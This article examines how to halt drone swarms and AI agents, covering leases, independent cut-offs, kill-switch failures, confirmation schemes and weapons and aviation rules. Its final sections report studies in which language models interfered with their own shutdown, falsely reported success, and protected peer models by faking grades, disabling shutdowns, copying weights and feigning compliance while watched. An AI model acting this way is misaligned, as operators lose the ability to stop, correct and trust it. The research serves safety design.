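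If two small robots are 10 metres apart and neither can exceed 1 metre per second, they can't meet in less than five seconds, so either can safely continue for almost that long. For drones half a metre apart that can each fly at 5 metres per second, that limit is 0.05 seconds. The fallback is therefore useful for a widely spaced swarm and nearly useless in a tight formation, unless the other robots reliably follow known paths.

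Another approach is to fly so that stopping is always safe. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) describes a method in which each robot always keeps a collision-free braking path, without exchanging messages. The path is a straight line in the robot's current direction, with constant deceleration. A robot moving at speed v, with a maximum deceleration of a and time steps of Δt, needs v/(a × Δt) steps to stop, rounded up. For example, a robot moving at 10 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

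Each robot measures the position and speed of every other robot and computes their braking paths. For each step, it computes a plane halfway between itself and each of the others and plans to stay on its own side, with a margin for its size. Since all the robots follow the same rule, their braking paths can't cross. This would largely solve the problem of leases that expire at different times, because any drone could stop while its neighbours flew on.

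The proof assumes, however, that all the robots are identical, share synchronized time steps, measure one another perfectly and move without disturbances. Schildbach demonstrates the method only in two computed examples. The light-show drones in Melbourne couldn't hold their height in strong wind, so a braking path that ignores wind can't be guaranteed outdoors.

### A lease for AI agents

The same mechanism can stop software agents. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, October 2026) describes a system that supervises AI agents on supercomputers, where one command from an agent can start thousands of hours of computing. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells the system, so the results below are a vendor's tests of its own product.

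Each agent runs under a supervisor, a separate program that regularly sends a heartbeat signed by a hardware security device. For each valid heartbeat, a group of coordinators grants the agent a short lease and records the lease on a shared ledger. The supervisor uses its own clock to time the lease from when it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin. If the lease expires, the supervisor pauses the agent and every process the agent has started. It resumes them when a new lease arrives, but kills them if the security device reports tampering.

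In one test, 16 agents using an eight-billion-parameter language model had ten-second leases from four coordinators. The system needs three of the four to agree, and Metere shut down two. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, rather than after ten seconds, because the count starts early and allows for a margin. While paused, they sent no requests to the language model, although one request sent just before the pause still completed. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

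These leases depend on consensus, but here a stalled vote stops the agents instead of leaving them running, so anyone who can stall the vote can cause a false halt. Metere tested this with two compromised coordinators that approved only their own proposals. All the supervised processes paused. Because withholding approval left no proof of misconduct, the system couldn't remove the two coordinators and had to wait for a person to intervene.

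A false halt also occurred by accident during development, when the system promoted a computer to coordinator before that computer's software was ready. With three coordinators, every vote was necessary, so the whole group stopped until the computer came up.

Tests with real agents exposed a more serious fault. An early version paused the agent but not the simulation it had launched, because the simulation ran in a different process group. Its replacement stops everything the agent has started. Unlike a drone, which has a clear physical boundary, an agent can leave work running elsewhere, and a lease on the agent is of little use if that work can continue without one.

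All 16 agents and four coordinators ran on one computer. The test shows that expiry pauses agents on time when the coordinators fail, but not how often false halts would occur on a poor network.

### Rules that require a weapon or aircraft to stop

The law required something like a lease for some weapons long before computers existed. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. These weapons can't receive an order to stop, so the convention makes loss of control the trigger for disarming them.

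Amended Protocol II of 1996 limits how often self-destruct mechanisms may fail in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. At most 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

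If the first mechanism fails in 10% of cases and the backup fails independently, the backup can fail in 1% of cases and still keep the combined failure rate to one in 1,000. Two mediocre mechanisms can therefore meet a strict limit, provided that no shared fault disables both. A designer could combine a lease timer and a limited battery in this way. But one failure in 1,000 is still too many for a swarm that must stop completely, because the chance that at least one of 100 drones fails to stop is about 9.5%.

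Civil aviation rules prioritize predictability over speed. Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945, many classes of small drone must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less risk to people in the air and on the ground. For some higher-risk operations, the pilot must also be able to force the drone down by a means independent of the automatic flight controls. This helps if the autopilot is faulty, but the pilot's command must still reach the drone.

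In the United States, larger unmanned aircraft that have lost their control link can transmit the transponder code 7400. Air traffic controllers then know that the aircraft is following the lost-link procedure its crew loaded beforehand, and can keep other aircraft away. For a single aircraft in controlled airspace, following this procedure is often safer than descending immediately. It is much harder to keep other aircraft clear of a hundred drones following lost-link procedures at once.

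The US military's rules on autonomous weapons don't require constant contact with an operator. The first edition of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets on their own after losing communications. The January 2023 edition requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a period and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. This resembles a lease on the use of force, but a drone could comply by holding fire while it continues to fly.

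States have discussed a broader rule under the same UN convention. The December 2025 draft from its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), called for limits on the duration, area and number of engagements. It also asked states to ensure that such weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralizing themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a remote off switch and no timer could satisfy the draft, even though a jammer could stop the off signal from reaching it.

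The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement in a UN transcript. The convention's review conference ended that November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and on 21 November the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

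CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel, and notes that the agreement does not settle whether any future measures will be binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Autonomous weapons therefore still have no treaty of their own, and the conference added no requirement that they stop when contact is lost.

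### The military case against automatic stopping

Armed forces have good reasons to resist a duty to make swarms stop when they lose contact. Jamming is routine in war, and a swarm that stops after 15 seconds of silence lets an enemy defeat it with a cheap transmitter. Drones that land in enemy territory may be captured intact. Stopping also exposes any troops or convoy the drones were protecting. This is the reasoning behind the Modern War Institute proposal for drones that carry on without contact.

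Frequent renewals can also endanger the operator. A station that transmits every second gives an enemy a signal to locate, and drones that relay the renewals reveal themselves too. A force that depends on radio silence would have to choose between hiding its station and keeping its swarm running.

Some governments also object to any rule that could imply constant contact. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegation to the expert group said that references to human control shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

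These are strong arguments against a lease of a few seconds in combat, but much weaker arguments against any lease. A commander can grant permission for the planned length of the mission, perhaps 40 minutes, and renew it only if the mission runs over. Jamming then can't cut the mission short, and the station can stay silent. If the plan changes, the war ends or the drones attack the wrong people, and nobody can reach them, the swarm still stops when the lease expires. Schwencke (2026) similarly argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the US has more than moral reasons for preferring human supervision.

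However, a drone can do a lot of harm under a long lease. At 20 metres per second, a drone with an hour's permission can be 72 kilometres away when the lease expires. The lease therefore needs an area limit too. Since an enemy may jam or falsify satellite navigation, the drone should treat uncertainty about its position as a reason to stop attacking.

The commander can also set different time limits for different permissions. An armed drone might lose permission to select targets after five minutes without contact but keep permission to fly home for another 30. Jamming would then stop the attack, but the drone wouldn't have to land among the enemy. Some commanders will still find this unacceptable, because stopping the attack may be all the enemy wants. If they let the drone keep attacking without contact, they have to accept that their own order to cease fire might not get through.

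## Cutting power and confirming the stop

When a drone receives a valid halt order or its lease expires, the flight computer normally stops the motors. If the flight computer has crashed or an adversary controls it, the drone needs a second onboard device that can stop the motors independently.

### Why the cut-off needs its own parts

An independent cut-off has its own radio, small processor and switch in the drone's wiring. A fault in any part it shares with the flight computer can disable both. If the cut-off's software runs on the flight computer, one crash stops both programs. If the cut-off receives messages through the flight computer's radio, a compromised flight computer can block the halt order.

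EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls for the cut-off to have its own receiver, ground trigger and frequency band. A cut-off that triggers automatically when the drone leaves its permitted area should also get its position from a different system than the one used in normal flight. The guidance allows the cut-off to share the drone's battery, because a drone that loses all power comes down anyway. In its replies to comments, EASA accepted that a designer could instead show that no single failure would take the drone out of its area.

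In a swarm, a separate battery is still worth its weight because it lets the cut-off's radio keep relaying the stop order and replying to the operator after the drone loses main power.

Separate circuits can still fail together. The long-range drone in *Design, Control and Visual Navigation of the DelftaCopter* (2017) has two independently powered circuits, one for the autopilot and one for ending the flight. Both are modified versions of the same autopilot design and sit on one circuit board. Sharing a board saves weight and removes connectors that could fail, but a crack in the board or a flaw in the common design could disable both circuits.

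The relays should be separate from the flight computers too, so the cut-off radios should pass the halt order to one another. If the 80 drones beyond the station's range get the order through the flight computers' mesh network, a compromised flight computer can keep its drone flying by not passing the order to its own cut-off. A one-use halt token suits the radios' simple processors.

### Soft and hard stops

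A hard stop removes the drone's power to fly, whereas a soft stop leaves the flight computer in control. The table compares the options for a 2-kilogram drone flying at 10 metres per second, 60 metres up. The free-fall figures ignore air resistance.

| Stop | Time until it is on the ground | Energy at impact | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software stop (hover) | Stays in the air | None | Flight computer, navigation, motors |
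| Controlled landing | About 22 s | 9 joules | Flight computer, navigation, motors |
| Power cut with parachute | About 13 s | 20 joules | Cut-off and parachute |
| Power cut | About 3.5 s | 1,300 joules | Cut-off |

For comparison, European rules for low-risk flights forbid deliberately flying a drone over uninvolved people if it can hit them with 80 joules of energy, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

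*Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015) gives specifications for a 320-gram parachute device that plugs in between the battery and the drone, so the flight computer needs no changes. The device cuts the motors and opens the parachute within 140 milliseconds, and the drone slows to 4.5 metres per second within 10 metres. In a wind of 8 metres per second, though, a drone that takes 13 seconds to come down drifts about 100 metres.

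*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) proposes a device whose effect falls between a soft and a hard stop. It leaves a multirotor with too little propeller surface to resume normal flight, but enough for a pilot who still has some control to steer the descent away from people.

A designer can also use the soft stop first and keep the power cut as a backup. The cut-off receives the order, passes it to the flight computer and starts a 60-second timer. A working drone lands in about 22 seconds. If the motors are still drawing flight current after 60 seconds, the cut-off removes their power. A compromised flight computer can therefore keep the drone flying for at most another minute, or 600 metres. The timer has to outlast the chosen landing, because a drone that needs seven minutes to fly home would otherwise fall on the way. An operator who can't wait needs a second token that cuts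 the power at once.

The more destructive command should have stronger protection against mistakes. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, describe a server through which language models fly drones. The server immediately carries out emergency orders to land or return, but cuts the motors only after a second message containing a one-use code. In an early version, one of the two commands that cut the motors did not require the code, which made requiring it for the other nearly pointless.

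### The Army's kill switch

The test range where Marshall and Everson worked normally assigned a safety observer and an operator to every drone. With many drones in the air, this takes too many people, who may not be able to tell which drone has gone wrong. Marshall and Everson built their kill switch so that one person could stop a single drone or all eight.

Each drone carries an air unit with a 915 MHz radio, a hobbyist microcontroller board, its own battery and a relay in the flight computer's power supply. The ground station has a numbered switch for each drone, a kill-all switch and a revive-all switch. It broadcasts 6.67 times a second, and each broadcast requests an ID from every unit and repeats any kill command. If a unit hasn't answered for 15 broadcasts, or a little over two seconds, its light on the ground station's panel goes out.

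The one-byte messages worked around a fault in the radios. The radios' built-in commands were 19 bytes long, and a radio that received 21 of them at once crashed and had to be switched off and on again. Shorter messages reduced that risk, but they carry no signature, so the air unit acts on any matching byte from its radio, and the published note lists the values. A forged revive command would do less harm than a forged kill command, because the flight computer restarts with its motors disarmed.

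After bench-testing all eight units, Marshall and Everson ran two field tests with three of them. In the first, two units controlled lights 28 metres away, and the third was on a real drone that sat on the ground 7 metres away with its rotors spinning. The kill command cut power to the flight computer within a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds because the motors' speed controllers had a separate power supply. In the second test, a truck carried one unit up to 664 metres away. The kill command still worked within a fraction of a second, but the link dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, until the team adjusted the antenna.

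The team did not test the switch in flight, where those 2.5 seconds matter most. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 25 metres with its rotors turning and no computer to balance it. If it then fell from a height of 60 metres, it would travel about another 35 metres horizontally before hitting the ground. It could also veer off in any direction, which a ground test can't show.

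Cutting the motors' control signals instead of the main power may not stop the motors immediately. In *FTS*, a discussion among builders of ArduPilot drones, one builder prefers cutting the signals because a switch in the main power line is another part that can fail. Another replies that some speed controllers don't stop at once when the signal disappears.

The distance a drone travels after the cut also matters if the device triggers automatically at a boundary. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) sets an inner boundary so that a drone that loses motor power there will still fall inside the outer one. The margin between the two must be at least v × (t + √(2h/g)), where v is the drone's speed, t is the delay before the rotors stop, h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the Army figures, that is 60 metres. In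 *An Aerial Transport System in Marine GNSS-Denied Environment* (2024), a relay shuts off one motor if the drone leaves its permitted area or a safety observer sends a signal.

### When the cut-off itself fails

The relay in the Army's kill switch is "normally closed", meaning it lets current through when it has no power of its own. If the air unit's battery dies or its link fails, the drone keeps flying. Marshall and Everson chose this design so that a faulty part could not bring down a drone.

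There is a good case for using a normally closed relay, which stays closed when it loses power, on a test range. Suppose a cut-off fails once in 1,000 flight hours. If 100 drones fly for 26 minutes, there is about a 4% chance that at least one cut-off fails. A relay that opens when it loses power would turn each failure into a crash. With a normally closed relay, a failure matters only if the same drone also goes out of control. If drones go out of control once in 1,000 flight hours, independently of cut-off failures, both will happen to the same drone in about one in 50,000 such flights.

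Because its range is limited, the kill switch can't stop a drone that has flown out of radio contact, and stopping such drones is one of the main reasons for having a kill switch. At 10 metres per second, a runaway drone passes the tested distance of 664 metres in just over a minute.

An accident described by the AAIB shows how dangerous a failed kill switch can be. On 4 July 2019, the Australian company Alauda flew a 95-kilogram racing drone at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. Its kill switch had its own battery, its own frequency and a normally closed relay, and it worked in the check before take-off. About a minute into the flight, the pilot lost control. A colleague tried to operate the kill switch from a laptop, but nothing happened. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down and it crashed 40 metres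 from occupied houses.

The investigators couldn't establish why the kill switch failed. Its relay and a power lead had come off the circuit board, but the switch worked in every test with both reattached. The company had range-tested the flight controls at the site, but not the kill switch. The link was also one-way, so the switch could have failed at any time after take-off without anyone knowing.

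The AAIB thought a relay that opened when the kill switch lost power would have been safer, because the drone would probably have fallen inside the area cleared for the display. It also thought the switch should have triggered automatically when the control link failed. The Army and the AAIB could both be right, since a heavy drone near a crowd is more dangerous than a small one over a closed range.

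For the valley, a better option than either relay is to have the flight computer monitor the cut-off and land the drone if the cut-off stops responding. This avoids both a crash and continued flight without a working cut-off. The operator should see the failure too, and EASA asks for a way to detect that the cut-off is unavailable.

EASA's target for the cut-off device is a failure probability below 1% per flight hour. The guidance requires at least ten successful activations on the bench, ten on the ground and, for most drones, 20 in flight, though the flight tests may record the stop signal without cutting the power. After a single failure, testing must start again. Forty successes in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 7% per activation. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299. EASA also asks for as many activations as the device will perform in its lifetime,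 which could reach 299 if crews check the device every day. Even with a 1% failure rate per activation, an average of one device would fail if the operator had to cut power to all the drones in a swarm of 100.

Some later systems address the weaknesses of the Army's design. *Wireless event-based kill-switch for safe and autonomous UAS operation* (Uddin, Ahad and Kafi, 2023) presents a kill switch for sixteen drones that authorizes commands and can also trigger by itself. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Custom & COTS Hardware & Software Solutions for Next-Generation Vehicle Systems* describes a commercial unit with two independent processors, which its maker designed so that no single failure ends the flight. A draft European standard on ending drone flights does less to address forged commands. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, it requires independence from the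 drone's other systems but leaves out IT security.

In a flight test by Ramos Silva and Burke, a safety pilot used a radio kill switch on two hovering quadcopters, and both dropped to the ground. The switch bypassed the language model and its server, but it worked by disarming the drones, and disarming still relies on the autopilot.

### What a confirmation proves

Marshall and Everson's air unit sends its "kill-confirmed" message immediately after signaling the relay to open, without checking that the relay has opened or that the rotors have stopped. In the field test, the confirmation could have reached the operator more than two seconds before the rotors stopped, and the unit would have sent the same message if the relay had jammed.

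Software reports have the same problem. In Ramos Silva and Burke's mostly simulated flights, the language models reported success in 62 of 123 failed trials. In 30 of those, the model repeated a false success message from the server. In 20 failed trials, the model continued after a "success" reply that confirmed only that the drone had accepted a command to move, not that it had arrived.

A useful confirmation must therefore distinguish "order received" from "motors stopped" and "on the ground". The last two should come from measurements, preferably of more than one kind. One of the team's real drones had a barometer that warmed up on the ground and then cooled in the airflow from the propellers, so the drone sank while its altitude reading stayed steady. A landing report that combined altitude, motor current and acceleration would be less likely to be wrong.

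The cut-off should make these measurements and sign the report with a key that the flight computer can't read. An adversary who has compromised the flight computer then can't fake a report that the drone has landed without compromising the cut-off too.

### Collecting a hundred replies

All eight Army units replied as soon as they received a command, so their replies collided. The station repeated the command every 150 milliseconds, and each repeat caused another burst of replies. Marshall and Everson recommended turning off each drone's kill switch once its confirmation had arrived, to reduce the traffic.

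Giving each drone its own time slot avoids most collisions. If drone 1 waits 5 milliseconds after the order, drone 2 waits 10 and so on, 100 drones within range can all reply in half a second. The Army units already had numbers that could have been used to assign their slots. If the drones instead choose among 100 slots at random, each has only a 37% chance of getting a slot to itself. The station can announce which replies it has received so that the remaining drones try again, but collecting every reply this way typically takes about five attempts, or 2.5 seconds.

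In the valley, most replies also have to cross several hops. Suppose 20 drones are one hop from the station, 30 are two hops away, 30 are three and 20 are four. Forwarding every reply separately takes 250 transmissions even if none fails. Combining the replies takes only 100:

1. Each drone remembers which neighbour it first received the halt order from. These links form a tree with the station at its root.
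2. A drone at the end of a branch sends its report to that neighbour.
3. Every other drone waits for the reports from its branches, adds its own and sends one combined report towards the station.

A combined report can be a list of 100 bits, one for each drone. This is safer than a count because a drone reported twice still sets only one bit. But if a relay fails before passing on its report, the reports from its whole branch are lost, so each drone needs a timeout and an alternative route.

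Combining halt reports also lets a compromised relay falsify them. Drone 23 can mark drone 57 as halted while drone 57 is still flying, and the operator may then send the helicopter towards it. Individual signatures would prevent this, but 100 signatures of 512 bits each take 51 seconds to send at the heavily spread rate of 1,000 bits per second, compared with a tenth of a second for the list.

Secret receipts are much shorter. Before launch, each cut-off stores its own random 128-bit number, and the station keeps a copy of all 100. A cut-off releases its number only once its sensors show that the drone has stopped. Relays combine the numbers with XOR, which adds them bit by bit without carrying, so the result is always 128 bits long. The station does the same calculation for the drones on the list and compares the results. Drone 23 can't add drone 57 to the list without knowing drone 57's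 number. The list and the combined receipt take less than a quarter of a second to send.

However, a single false number invalidates the combined receipt, and the station must then ask for the numbers individually. A number that arrives by two routes cancels itself out, so each report must follow only one path. Receipts also can't stop drone 23 from withholding genuine reports. Withholding them delays the helicopter but is less dangerous than falsely reporting that the air is clear.

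### What silence means

A silent drone may have halted but its reply was lost, or it may have crashed, gone out of range or failed to act on the order. Its flight computer may also have failed while its motors are still running. The operator can't determine which of these happened from the silence alone, but can estimate how likely it is that the drone is still flying.

Suppose 2% of the drones miss or ignore the order and never reply, and the other 98% halt but 10% of their replies get lost. Then 9.8% of all drones are halted and silent, and 2% are flying and silent. A silent drone therefore has about a 17% chance of still flying. If 97 drones have confirmed and three haven't, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the three is flying.

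Repeating the request makes continued silence stronger evidence that a drone is still flying. If losses are independent, a halted drone fails to answer all three requests only 0.1% of the time, so a drone that answers none of them is about 95% likely to be flying. The calculation is less reliable if one cause blocks every reply, such as floodwater over a landed drone's antenna. A ridge that blocks the replies may also have blocked the order, which makes it more likely that the drone is still flying.

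The operator shouldn't ask only the drones that are still flying to report. That would save traffic, but a drone that never received the order wouldn't answer, and its silence would look like a successful stop.

### Other evidence of a stop

The operator can also watch the drones from outside or wait for their leases to expire.

| Evidence | What the operator learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
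| Signed acknowledgement | A particular drone received the order and measured that it had stopped | Its sensors or cut-off may be faulty or compromised, or it may have moved since |
| Radar or camera | Something is or isn't flying in the area the sensor covers | A drone may be hidden or too small to detect, and the operator may not know which one it is |
| Expired lease | Every drone with a working timer and intact software has begun to stop | A drone may be compromised, or its timer or fallback may have failed |

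Acknowledgements identify individual drones, so they narrow the search for any that haven't stopped. A camera doesn't rely on the drone's own report, but it can't see behind a ridge. Radar may lose a drone close to the ground, where reflections from the terrain hide it, so a drone that disappears from the screen hasn't necessarily landed. Relying on a lease to expire requires no reply or line of sight, but operators have to wait for the lease to run out.

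In the valley, the operator needs the landing confirmations, the last reports and the lease. If 97 of the 100 drones confirm that they have landed, the operator has to find only three. Their last reports show where to look. A drone last heard from 12 seconds ago, flying at up to 10 metres per second, is within 120 metres of its reported position. With a two-minute lease and a fallback of landing on the spot, any missing drone that is working properly will be on the ground within about 142 seconds of its last lease renewal.

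After that, only a faulty or compromised drone can still be in the air, and the helicopter crew can look for it with a camera before they enter the valley. If they have to go in sooner, they should assume all three are still flying.

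## When units or relays are AI agents that can refuse

So far, every uncompromised drone in the valley has followed fixed rules to check a halt order's signature, pass the order on and stop. A unit controlled by an AI model may behave differently, because its response to the order comes from training rather than from a rule a programmer wrote. Even when every part works and no adversary is involved, it may receive a genuine order and keep going, or fail to pass the order on.

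### How interruptions distort learning

A reinforcement learning program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward, so if interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid whatever leads the operator to interrupt. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem for a single learner in 2016. They called a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not affect how well its final behaviour would perform without interruptions.

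When several units learn together, one can also learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the penalty for doing so is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it even when there is snow on the road. Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single learner wouldn't prevent this.

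In the paper's model, each unit keeps a table of the total reward it expects from each action in each situation. When the operator presses the stop button, the unit obeys with probability θ, which rises towards 1 during training. The system is safely interruptible if it meets two conditions:

1. Some schedule for θ lets the units keep trying every action in every situation, however long training lasts.
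2. Given the current tables, the situation and the action taken, the chance of any particular update to a table doesn't depend on θ.

Whether a system meets the second condition depends on what each unit can observe. If each unit sees what all the others did, it can record a separate value for each combination of actions. Interruptions then change how often a combination occurs, but not what it leads to. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such units are safely interruptible if they explore enough and their learning rule does not depend on interruptions, which is true of Q-learning, a standard method.

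The guarantee fails if units see only their own actions. Suppose units A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward when their choices match. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. B currently prefers 1 but picks at random in 10% of steps, so without interruptions it chooses 0 in 5% of steps. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, B chooses 0 in only 0.5% of steps. A then learns that choosing 0 is worth less, although the rules of the game haven't changed.

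The paper's remedy is to tell every unit after each step whether any unit was interrupted, and to have all units discard every step with an interruption. The proof then works again. In a real swarm, though, the signal would have to reach every unit over the same poor links as the halt order. Discarding those steps would also waste a lot of experience. If each of 100 units is independently interrupted in 1% of steps, the swarm has to discard about 63% of all steps.

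The proof also requires that units sometimes ignore the stop button during training, so that they can explore. In one schedule that meets this requirement, m units that have been in the same situation n times ignore up to 1/n^(1/m) of the interruptions. After 10,000 visits, that is at most 1% for two units but 91% for 100 units. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every unit at every step, and they expect that units could explore less in practice. Even so, this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

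These theorems cover units that use lookup tables and can observe the whole situation. The paper leaves neural networks to later work. The theorems also assume that the operator can interrupt a unit. The paper states that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge," which is true of one machine within reach but not of a swarm in a valley where the terrain blocks the operator's signal.

### Shutdown experiments with language models

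A language model can resist an operator's interruption without having experienced one before. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned it that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The researchers recorded whether the model interfered with the shutdown.

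In tests, several AI models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism. Rates differed widely between models, and some interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer gives a model its standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for swarm designers, who would naturally put a rule about halting in the system prompt.

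The same group, Palisade Research, ran a physical version in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw, through the dog's camera, a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulation but didn't end it. With only ten physical trials, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The robot's design matters more than the rate, because the button worked through software that the model could reach and the shutdown took effect only at the model's next action.

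### Whether unclear instructions explain the results

A model told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown has conflicting instructions. In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue that this conflict explains resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive does. They built a shutdown test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it went straight ahead with the step that would shut it down, which is stricter than counting only successful interference as noncompliance.

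| What the model knew in advance | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last two versions. All three models complied every time the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Gemini's written reasoning often described the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. This possibility came up in 89% of the cases where Gemini had been told in advance to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once.

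A participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot repeated part of this experiment with o4-mini, using 100 runs per condition. Under one of the original prompts, the model interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in the original experiment. It did not interfere in any of the runs with the clarified instructions.

Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, but these didn't eliminate the resistance. The Google DeepMind team tested those instructions in its own set-up and found that they worked less well than the instructions it had written. The team concluded that models are very sensitive to wording, and it didn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

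Critics who commented on the post replied that the motive isn't the main point. They worry about exactly this kind of reasoning, in which a model works out that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, and they said a developer can't write a special instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that a model whose priorities can be set in plain words is much less worrying than one with lasting goals of its own. The two sides disagree less about the experiment than about what it implies for future models. Even the title of the paper by Schlatter and colleagues attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

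The ambiguity explanation is only partly reassuring for an operator, because a drone that keeps flying to finish its survey is as dangerous to the helicopter as one that keeps flying to avoid being shut down. An emergency halt also nearly always arrives while the units have unfinished work, so an operator can't count on the condition in which all three models complied without special wording.

If an AI agent obeys the halt order in all 1,000 test runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if failures are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 100 units will ignore the order.

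### When the task would shut down another model

A relay that passes on a halt order stops other units as well as itself. The closest published test of whether AI agents will do this is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), which covers eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

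Each model worked as an agent for a fictional company. In some scenarios, it had to grade a second AI agent whose results were too poor to pass, and company policy was to shut down any agent that failed. In others, it had to clear or move files on a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing either job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. Nobody told the model to protect the other agent. It had only a record of their 47 rounds of cooperation games, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

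The researchers counted how often models gave false grades, interfered with the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights without authorization, and pretended to obey while monitored. For false grades, they subtracted the rate at which the model inflated grades when no shutdown was at stake, according to the supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*. All eight models protected the other agent in at least some of these ways, at rates of up to 99%. They protected cooperative partners more often, but also protected partners they recognized as uncooperative.

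*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when another agent was present, but in 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. In a swarm, an open refusal is much easier to handle than a hidden one, because the operator knows to send the order another way.

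According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that most earlier cases of models scheming to avoid their own shutdown depended on prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Pressure to finish the task is also a poor explanation for peer preservation, because finishing it as instructed would have shut the other agent down. The causes remain unknown, though Song's team suggests role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm or a real preference for preservation.

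A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the eight models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that models protect their peers and usually protect trusted ones more, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up, it also got different results, possibly because Google had updated the model. An operator whose units use a model hosted by another company could have the same problem, because the model may change after the swarm passes a halt test and make the result a poor guide to how the units will behave.

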